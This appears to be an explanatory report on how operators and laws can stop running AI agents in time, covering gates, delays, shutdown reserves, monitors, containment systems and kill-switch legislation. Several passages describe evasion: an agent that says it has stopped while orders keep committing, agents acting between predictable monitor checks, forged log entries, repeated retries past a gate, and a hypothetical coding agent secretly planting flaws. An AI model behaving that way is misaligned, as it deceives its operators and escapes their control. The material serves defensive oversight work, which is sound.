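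| Stop control | What the operator sees | What the supplier's records show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message asking the model to stop | The model replies "I have stopped" at 30 seconds | The suspicious order commits at 90 seconds and another at 130 | Fail |
| Ending the worker process | The process exits at 26 seconds | The suspicious order commits at 90 seconds | Fail |
| Cancelling the agent's password | The password stops working at 31 seconds | The suspicious order commits at 90 seconds, and more follow from a session that was already open | Fail |
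| Blocking orders at the supplier's website | The block is confirmed at 66 seconds in the slowest drill | No suspicious or later order commits in 300 drills | Pass, for the declared load and hours |

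## What protects against effects that no person can stop in time?

Nobody could stop the ordering agent's e-mails and deletions in time, so the operator left them out of the contract and removed the agent's permission for both. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that only measures taken before the agent runs, such as these, reduce the risk of irreversible effects. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They are mainly concerned with systemic events, in which one fault hits many firms at once because their agents run on the same model.

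### The impossibility theorem

In their model, irreversible commits arrive at random at an average rate Λ. The probability of at least one within a period T is

P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

and it is the same under every runtime policy, whatever the number of monitors, the alarm threshold, the schedule of checks or the power to intervene. Suppose one such commit occurs every 1,000 days on average. The probability over a year is then 31 percent, and it is still 31 percent if the operator doubles the number of monitors. If the operator takes away enough of the agent's permissions to cut the rate to a tenth, the probability falls to 3.6 percent.

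The result depends on an assumption called commit exogeneity. Under this assumption, the commit takes no time and its rate depends only on which actions are within the agent's reach, so nothing the controller does while the agent is running can change the rate. It follows almost directly that the number of commits has the same distribution under every policy, and Nagaraj and Lee present the theorem as a corollary of the assumption. Their simulations agree with the theorem to within 0.004, but this agreement was nearly guaranteed because the simulated catastrophe arrives independently of the controller.

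An operator who halts agents on early signs of trouble can lower the risk even if the final commit comes without warning. If an agent is halted for good after six months because of some other alarm, it can't make a disastrous payment in the ninth month. With the numbers above, halting the agent halfway through the year would cut the probability from 31 to 17 percent. The model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the rate stays the same after a halt. The defence of this assumption is that a controller that learns of a commit only when it happens can't halt the agent beforehand, however fast the controller is. That is correct for an effect that gives no warning, but it doesn't cover halts made earlier for other reasons.

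Nagaraj and Lee also note that their assumption stops applying if some time passes between the start of an action and the point of no return. The controller can then influence the outcome, and its influence increases as that time grows beyond the controller's delay. A settlement delay, a confirmation step or a commit in stages creates such an interval. They count all of these as prevention, because somebody has to build them into the system before it runs.

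With that definition, the theorem is an argument for gates and delays. A person can still prevent an irreversible effect while an agent is running, for example by refusing a payment held at a gate. The paper's examples include a trading desk whose order gateway rejects any order above a fixed limit, and a coding agent that can read the production files but not change them.

### Keeping up with gradual harm

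For reversible harm that builds up gradually, the same model gives a condition for when control is fast enough. The average time to detect the problem plus the time to react must be shorter than the escape time, which is how long the system takes to drift from its normal state to its limit. The average detection time is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / I)

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and I measures how much each check reveals about the fault.

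In one worked case, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards its limit. The margin is 2 units and the drift is 0.1 units a second, so the escape time is 20 seconds. A monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and, with α = 0.001 and I = 0.2, needs about 35 checks to gather enough evidence to raise the alarm. Detection takes 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, well within the 20 seconds.

At one check every 10 seconds, 35 checks take almost six minutes, which is too slow to catch a 20-second drift. With these values, the longest workable interval is about 0.57 seconds. Even that leaves no margin, because the formula gives an average and about half of the detections could take longer.

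Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance of the error to 60 percent of a single monitor's, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 50 percent. In the extreme case, all five read the same log, and one forged entry makes them all wrong. All the monitors can also miss the same fault. If they all count how many files a coding agent deletes but none records which ones, they raise no alarm when the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the main version at the same rate.

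### What a gate changes

With a gate, the commit depends on the controller's decision, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold. The next table uses the earlier rate of one dangerous attempt in 1,000 days, and its other numbers are invented.

| Protection | Attempts that commit | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 31% |
| A gate on every route that misses 1 attempt in 100 | 1% | 0.4% |
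| The same gate, but 1 attempt in 10 takes another route | 10.9% | 3.9% |
| A perfect gate, but 1 attempt in 10 takes another route | 10% | 3.6% |

Making the gate more accurate barely helps while actions can still bypass it, so an operator with limited time should look for unguarded routes first.

The table assumes that the agent stops trying after a refusal. If it instead tries 100 slightly different versions of the same payment, and the gate has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. The operator can prevent this by suspending the agent's access after a few refusals.

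### Holding the effect until someone decides

SoundGate, the gate from *Stop Means Stop*, is a separate program between an agent's tools and the outside world. To send an e-mail, for example, a tool has to submit it to the gate, which enforces Khan's four clauses. The gate holds the effect while an approval is pending, discards it after a rejection, ignores repeats from a resumed run, and refuses whatever the run submits after a cancellation or a timeout.

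The gate doesn't rely on the agent framework to pause anything, so it also holds the e-mail that would otherwise go out while a person is still considering a related action.

The gate blocked every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks and still released the effects that a person had approved. With live models in LangGraph, the number of effects released during an approval pause fell to zero. In the customer-service episodes of τ-bench, the gate refused no legitimate changes. Khan also checked a mathematical model of the gate's core across 75 million states and found no difference between the model and the actual program over 12 million operations. This is strong evidence for the core, but it doesn't prove that the program always behaves like the model.

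Each change to the outside world took about 1 millisecond longer with the gate. When the gate also saved its decisions to disk, it could admit about 12,000 effects a second. Neither would noticeably slow most agents. The wait for a decision matters more, because it may take minutes and also delays everything that depends on the held effect.

The guarantee holds only if every covered effect passes through the gate. Khan provides two ways to make the operating system force network traffic through it, but neither covers a tool that writes to a shared folder or passes data to another program on the same computer. For example, an agent might save a payment file in a folder that the accounting software processes at midnight. The software would then send the payment, even though the agent sent nothing over the network. The operator has to block that route separately, by denying the agent access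 to the folder or by putting a second gate in front of the accounting software.

If many firms used the same gate, the common exposure that concerns Nagaraj and Lee would return. A flaw in a program installed at a thousand firms could open a thousand gates on the same day.

### Checking permission at the moment of commit

A permission can lapse between the approval and the effect. Suppose a manager approves a payment at 10:00:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:00:03, but the money still leaves at 10:00:05. A gate that checks permission only when the agent submits the payment will let it through, so the gate has to check again immediately before committing the payment.

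Even then, the withdrawal of permission may arrive between the check and the commit. Zhan and colleagues close this gap with a lock that only one process can hold at a time. A device command has to hold the lock while the gateway checks its permission and records it as committed. A stop command needs the same lock. If the stop command gets the lock first, the gateway refuses the device command. If the device command gets it first, the stop command is too late to block it, and the log shows this.

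Effects and stop commands at the same site may have to wait briefly for each other. A more serious limitation is that the lock covers only the gateway's own record, not what an outside service does later. If a bank queues the payment for ten minutes, the real commit point is at the bank, and the bank would have to make the final check.

The check also has to establish whose permission counts when one agent works for another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent to the unexpired permissions shared by every member of its chain of delegation. Suppose a manager may pay up to $10,000, the planning agent up to $2,000, and the agent that makes the payment up to $500 until 5 p.m. The check would then block a $600 payment at any time and a $400 payment after 5 p.m.

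Tallam's decision program takes less than 10 microseconds per check, so repeating the check at the commit adds almost no delay. The tests covered only this program, and nobody has yet evaluated the whole design with live agents.

### A compulsory delay

A gate can also hold every effect for a fixed time, then let it through unless someone has objected. Such delays suit systems that record permissions on a blockchain, a shared ledger that computers update in batches called blocks. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) want every agent to act under a time-limited authorisation from an identifiable person. They criticise schemes that settle disputes by voting afterwards, because a single bad decision can empty a shared trading fund instantly.

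Suppose an agent submits a transfer at block 0, and the transfer takes effect at block 64. A revocation takes 20 blocks to become final, after which the network can no longer drop it.

| Revocation sent at block | Final at block | Transfer due at block 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Blocked, with 39 blocks to spare |
| 43 | 63 | Blocked, with one block to spare |
| 50 | 70 | May go ahead |

The network might act on the revocation sent at block 50 before it is final, but the operator can't count on that. The last safe block for sending one is block 43. If the alarm takes 5 blocks and the person takes another 15, the sign of trouble has to appear within the first 23 blocks of the 64-block delay.

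By the same calculation, a delay must be longer than the time until the first sign appears plus the stop latency L, which includes the time until the withdrawal of permission takes effect everywhere.

Providers can delay permanent deletion in the same way. If a cloud provider keeps every deleted database for seven days before destroying it, the customer has a week to notice a mistake. With that delay, the nine-second deletion at PocketOS would have caused only an outage, provided that the backups had the same protection and the agent's token couldn't shorten the delay.

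A delay also holds up every legitimate action. If a business makes 1,000 payments a day and each waits ten minutes, about seven will be waiting at any moment, which is easy to tolerate. A ten-minute delay on share trades could make the agent useless, because the price will have moved.

A delay also gives no protection if nobody is watching, because the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. A hold blocks the action until someone approves it. Delays are therefore better suited to frequent actions of moderate value, and holds to rare actions that could ruin the operator.

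### A reserve for shutting down

The shutdown reserve in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which keeps back enough time and money to stop an agent's cloud jobs, follows a simple rule. Let t be the time left before the deadline, m the money left, s the longest time a shutdown can take, Δ the time between checks, and c the highest cost per minute. After each check, the jobs may continue only if

t ≥ s + Δ and m ≥ c × (s + Δ)

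In the earlier example, s was 4 minutes, Δ was 1 minute and c was $3, so the jobs could continue only if at least 5 minutes and $15 were left. Δ is easy to forget, but without it the shutdown can finish late. If the control program reserved only 4 minutes, it would let the jobs continue at a check with 4.5 minutes left. By the next check, only 3.5 minutes would be left, and the shutdown would finish 30 seconds late. If the program reserved the full 5 minutes, it would start the shutdown at the 4.5-minute check and finish with 30 seconds to spare.

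The control program also has to test the condition whenever the agent asks to start more work. Suppose $25 is left and the agent asks to double its jobs, which would raise c to $6 a minute. The required reserve would become 6 × 5 = $30, so the program should refuse. If it waited for the next scheduled check, the jobs could already be spending money needed for the shutdown.

With this method, the agent can't use the whole budget. A $15 reserve leaves $85 of a $100 budget for useful work. The method fails if the operator underestimates s or c. If a fault at the cloud provider makes the shutdown last 10 minutes instead of 4, the shutdown costs $30, at least twice what is left in the budget. Longer shutdowns seem most likely when many customers are trying to stop their jobs at once, so the operator should measure s under those conditions if possible.

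The agreement in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* can also end without the agent or any person having to act. If the deadline passes without the agreed result, the program that controls the agent's tools closes the contract and returns the client's deposit.

### An automatic reflex

If harm has started and grows by the second, the quickest remedy is a simple program that acts without asking a person or a language model. Nguyen and colleagues included such a program in their radio test network alongside its AI agents. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, took 73.74 seconds to deal with interference in a typical case. Language models are not guaranteed to answer within a second, so the simple program responds first.

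When the network admits an experiment, it calculates which part of the radio channel to block in an emergency. The reflex then compares the estimated interference with the limit every 100 milliseconds and applies the block if the estimate is too high, even if the agents have crashed. If the excess begins just after a comparison, the reflex detects it up to 100 milliseconds later. Allowing another 100 milliseconds for the block to take effect gives a total of 200 milliseconds, more than 350 times faster than the agents. The 200 milliseconds is calculated from the design, whereas the agents' 73.74 seconds was measured.

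The agents are still useful because a prepared response can be cruder than necessary. They can look for the cause and choose a remedy that lets more of the experiment continue. A separate gate calculates how their proposed remedy would affect the interference and blocks it if the interference would exceed the limit.

The reflex cannot respond to a change until the measuring instrument delivers a new reading. If readings arrive every 5 seconds, the reflex compares the same number with the limit 50 times before the next one. It can also miss interference in places where nobody measures, and the study left sensors at the edge of the test area to later work.

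Nagaraj and Lee show how the timing of checks can leave an agent unmonitored. If five monitors all check at the same moment every 10 seconds, the agent goes unchecked for almost 10 seconds at a time. Spacing the checks evenly reduces the gap to 2 seconds, but an agent that knows the schedule can act between checks. Shifting each check by a random amount within its 2-second slot keeps the gap below 4 seconds and makes the timing hard to predict.

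An automatic response triggered by the first harmful effect can't prevent that effect. The operator can sometimes set the trigger earlier, for instance at 80 percent of the permitted interference, but this causes more false alarms. A single irreversible action may have no earlier level to detect, in which case the only protections are holding the action, delaying it or not giving the system permission to take it.

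### Containing what has already spread

When prevention fails, an operator can still try to limit the damage. Tallam lists rolling back a committed effect as a possible response to an agent's action. If the effect has already reached the outside world, however, rolling it back means compensating for it, which depends on what a later action can restore. Stopping bad information from causing further effects is often more promising.

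AIRLOCK, the system that Zhan and colleagues built for this, records which agent has read which output. After an alert, it uses these records to find every agent and waiting action that depends on the faulty output. By default, it pauses all of them and leaves the rest of the system running. It can also calculate a smaller set of controls that still keeps the faulty information from reaching the effects the operator wants to protect.

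The calculation counts only controls that can act before the effect occurs. It allows 50 milliseconds for planning and normally 400 milliseconds for delivery, so it ignores any control whose target could act within the next 450 milliseconds. In practice, commands sometimes took 2.3 seconds. AIRLOCK therefore starts with a broad hold and lifts the unnecessary parts only after each site has confirmed its controls. Effects can still escape before that confirmation, but none did afterwards in the main tests.

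In the smart-home test with the late alert, AIRLOCK blocked every remaining wrong lamp command, while an unrelated automation agent carried out all ten of its own commands. Pausing everything that depended on the wrong schedule also stopped the assistant from answering. The smaller set of controls let the assistant keep answering, but it gave about 33 answers based on the wrong schedule. The researchers had declared the answers unprotected, which is reasonable for chat about a lamp but might not be for medical advice.

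AIRLOCK needs an alert that points to the right source, and it assumes that agents don't deliberately evade its records. It also doesn't retrieve anything that has left the system, so the problem can remain after the agent is gone.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The case concerns a fictional company that uses an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The agent may be secretly pursuing aims of its own, and part of the argument is that the company could shut the agent down.

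They raise three challenges to that claim: the time between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. The third seems the hardest to address with a faster stop. Robots sold in April would still contain a flaw that the agent planted in March, even if the company discovered the flaw in June and switched the agent off within a second. The company needs a way to disable or update those robots, and the time this takes belongs in L. Alternatively, it can keep new code out of products until someone has checked it independently.

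Because of the capability challenge, a take-down time that stays the same can become inadequate. A company that needs an hour to withdraw the agent may be safe while the agent needs a day to do serious damage, but not once a newer model can do the same damage in 40 minutes. The scenario contains no measured times, so it shows what a safety case should address, but not how well a real company would do.

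### Tired reviewers and harmful stops

A common objection to gates is that they move the burden to the people who have to decide. *Stop Means Stop* explicitly excludes the quality and timeliness of those decisions from its guarantees. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent payment out of habit, the gate will release it.

Even an alert reviewer can fall behind. If agents submit 300 effects an hour and each decision takes 15 seconds, the reviewer can handle only 240 an hour. After eight hours, 480 effects are waiting for review, and the reviewer is probably strongly tempted to click "approve all".

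The objection holds for a gate that asks a person about every request, but a gate can decide many cases by rule. In the main example of *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent arranges a family's trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. With each request, the agent must supply a proof that the action meets these terms, and a small program checks the proof. When someone uses a forged e-mail to try to get the passport sent elsewhere, the program rejects the request because the recipient isn't allowed by the contract. The program doesn't need to recognise the fraud, and nobody has to review the request.

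Somebody has to write those rules, and any mistake in them carries into every decision. The hotel ratings in the example come from an AI model, and both sides agree to accept them. If the model rates a bad hotel 8 out of 10, the proof is still valid and the booking goes through.

Rules for single actions also miss harmful combinations. An agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment can make 50 payments of $900. Tallam's design tracks the agent's earlier actions in the session, and the travel contract limits total spending, so either could catch these payments if whoever wrote the rule anticipated them. People can then concentrate on rare cases that no rule covers, though how well they would judge those cases is untested.

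The other objection is that refusing or delaying an action can do harm. Suppose a trading agent buys shares and at the same moment sells a matching contract to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If the gate lets the purchase through but holds the sale, the firm is exposed to the loss the sale was meant to cover. The gate should hold both or release both. SoundGate does not guarantee this for operations with several stages, so the operator would have to combine the two trades into one request before they reach the gate.

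A milder intervention may be enough in other cases. Besides pausing an action or passing it to a person, Tallam's design can change the action's details, narrow the agent's permissions or delay the action until a condition is met. If an agent orders ten times too many spare parts, the design could let the normal quantity through immediately and hold the rest for a buyer to review, so the factory would not run out.

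Tallam's default is to refuse an action unless every applicable control confirms it. That suits payments and deletions, but not tasks such as controlling a patient's medication or a building's heating. If the gate for the heating loses contact in winter, it should switch to a fixed moderate setting instead of refusing every command. Someone has to choose and test that setting before the agent takes over the heating.

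## Do any laws say how quickly an AI system must stop?

No law in force seems to set a time, in seconds or minutes, within which a running AI agent must stop. The operator of the ordering agent chose to measure how long the agent takes to stop and to declare a deadline.

The broadest evidence comes from Perez, who examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding stopping requirement, even counting powers to order a stop, duties to carry one out and duties to build in a way to stop the system. He doesn't claim to have covered every country. He reprints the seven sets of provisions, and their terms on timing are given below.

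| Instrument | Main stopping requirement | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it | None for the halt; at most 15 working days for a correction or recall that an authority demands |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Agencies may request an emergency shutdown | None |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a firm to end a breach of its safety duties | None |
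| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | "Promptly" |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop producing and spreading illegal content | "Promptly" |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat | None |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI content | 96 hours |

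California's 96-hour deadline is the only limit in hours, and it has little to do with emergencies. The provider has 96 hours from discovering the change to revoke the customer's licence. Revocation doesn't switch the system off, but the customer must then stop using it. Where a law says "promptly", a court can decide afterwards whether four hours was too long, but an operator can't check beforehand whether a stop is fast enough to comply.

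Of the forty documents, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, a voluntary company policy, comes closest to calling for a declared deadline. It tells developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off and how long each would take to reach every endpoint, but it sets no maximum time.

### The European stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that checks invoices and triggers payments, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The invoice agent from the first example therefore probably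 wouldn't need a stop button under this article.

Where the article applies, the control must exist and work, since a button that did nothing would not bring the system to a safe halt. But the Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching it, so a button that took an hour to stop the system could arguably comply.

Under other articles, a company using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and a provider must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the stop button itself.

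The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, so Article 14 does not yet bind providers.

A stopping time could still appear in a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to show they meet the Act. In machine safety, an ISO standard already provides the calculation for light curtains. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was a confidential working draft, not yet open to public comment, and that the European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The draft's public description mentions oversight but no stopping time.

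### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the science minister may list shutdown among the minimum protective measures and recommend it to firms. If there is imminent danger to people's lives or bodies, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

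A firm may therefore have to use a control that nobody required it to build, and if it has no such control, it might well claim this as good cause for not complying. The provision requires no test and sets no deadline for compliance. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no shutdown requirement, but it provides for funding research into how to implement the existing one.

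### The American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Two members of the House introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee on 26 November, and its sponsor wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

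Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The government would check by audit, inspection or other means whether the company had carried out the order. The bill doesn't require a drill beforehand, although the department might add one in the detailed rules.

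The bill asks for action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident but sets no deadline for stopping the system. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, but the text does not make clear how long a company could delay before it counted as defying the order. The bill does set deadlines for other steps, giving the company 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order stays in force.

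An order can come only after an incident. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, so a stop ordered on that ground would come too late to prevent the initial harm. Interference with a shutdown mechanism also counts, which could allow an earlier order. But the definition excludes structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

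### Six places to interrupt an agent

A law that requires "the system" to stop also has to account for how many organisations run it. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent's program, which may retry or find another tool |
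| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud operator | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program and the tool calls it has issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips already in use, because export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects already under way in other systems |

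These stops cannot undo completed effects, and cutting the power may destroy the logs needed to work out what the agent did. According to Perez, no legal instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply, or provides for a stop at several places at once.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as stopping a single entity, when an agent may have handed work to other agents that keep running.

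Perez's list is incomplete. In the ordering example, the only control that passed the test was a block at the supplier's website, which belongs to another company. If every route to an effect passes through a single point like this, only that point's owner has to act in time. Otherwise, meeting the deadline depends on several organisations.

Suppose a complete stop needs the model provider, a cloud operator and the supplier, and each takes 20 minutes to read a request and act on it. The stop takes 20 minutes if all three receive the request at once, but an hour if each one passes it to the next only after acting on it.

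The EU AI Act relies on a chain of notices of this kind. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which companies learn of a problem but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The company responsible may also lack the technical means to stop the system, because a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, while the original developer may still be running the model.

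Perez finds no law that obliges the companies behind an agent to help stop it. He compares this with the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but no one could compel any of them to act. An operator who needs other companies to help stop an agent should therefore get their response times into a contract before declaring a deadline.

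Some researchers propose processors that run only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. If each renewal lasted 24 hours, refusing the next one would stop the processor within a day, without anyone sending a stop command. That is far too slow to stop a payment, but it might be useful against an agent that has copied itself to servers its operator can't reach.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

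The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 followed a demand with a time limit. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives these times for 12 June, in US Eastern Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes end |
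| About 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls |
| By about 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* also reports the 90-minute limit and cites a company spokesperson who described a strict deadline to Politico. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. An administration official told Axios that officials had held hours of talks with the company earlier that day but failed to persuade it to withdraw its newest model. The 90-minute limit was part of the demand that preceded the formal order. The order is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it set its own deadline.

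Access ended about nine hours after the call and four and a half hours after the letter. These delays don't measure how fast Anthropic's switch works, because the company was disputing the demand for part of that time.

The government was worried about a way around the models' safeguards. Ending access prevented anyone from using that method on Fable 5 after 10 p.m. But it could not take back any advice or attack code people had obtained since the public release three days earlier, or recall any order an agent running on Fable 5 had already sent.

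It is hard to judge whether 90 minutes was the right limit, because the government disclosed no specific finding and there is no known harm from which to calculate one. Cybersecurity experts later disputed the warning from Amazon that started the affair, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the known bypass. Perez notes that existing stopping provisions contain almost nothing about such a restart.

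### Should the law set a number?

With a fixed time limit, an inspector could run a drill, time the stop and fail a company that took too long. Under a standard such as "as soon as practicable", people could still dispute after the harm whether the company acted quickly enough. The EU has set a fixed limit before, in its five-second rule for alerts in algorithmic trading.

But the right time limit depends on the effect. A general limit of five minutes would be too long to stop a payment that leaves in 20 seconds, and might be dangerously short for other systems. Perez gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to be able to shut down "promptly" but also to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

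The June order shows another way a hasty stop can do harm, because the cyber-defenders who had been given Mythos 5 lost it along with everyone else. *The Once and Future Fable 2* argues that governments and companies should work out how to take down a model before they need to, because otherwise they may do it in a haphazard and destructive way. This is a stronger argument for preparing and rehearsing a stop than for any particular time limit.

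Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, opposes the Kill Switch bill altogether. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough and warns that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. A single legal time limit could worsen that problem if a company that can stop its system in 10 seconds sees no reason to do better than a 60-second limit. But some companies may have no working shutdown control, and for them a legal minimum would be an improvement.

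A law could instead require each operator to declare its own deadline for stopping named effects and show by testing that it is shorter than the window before those effects become irreversible. The US launch rules similarly require rocket operators to account for the delay in an abort, but don't fix the number of seconds. This approach seems better suited to agents, provided that someone independent checks the figures. Perez finds that many AI rules let the regulated company judge whether the conditions for a stop have been met, and a company could also overstate the window to make its deadline look short enough.

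Perez also proposes that the law allow more time for a shutdown by requiring a delay before certain actions become final. For example, banks might have to hold large transfers by agents for an hour. An inspector could test that rule without measuring how quickly anyone reacts. He would limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous, as it could be when a hospital orders blood.
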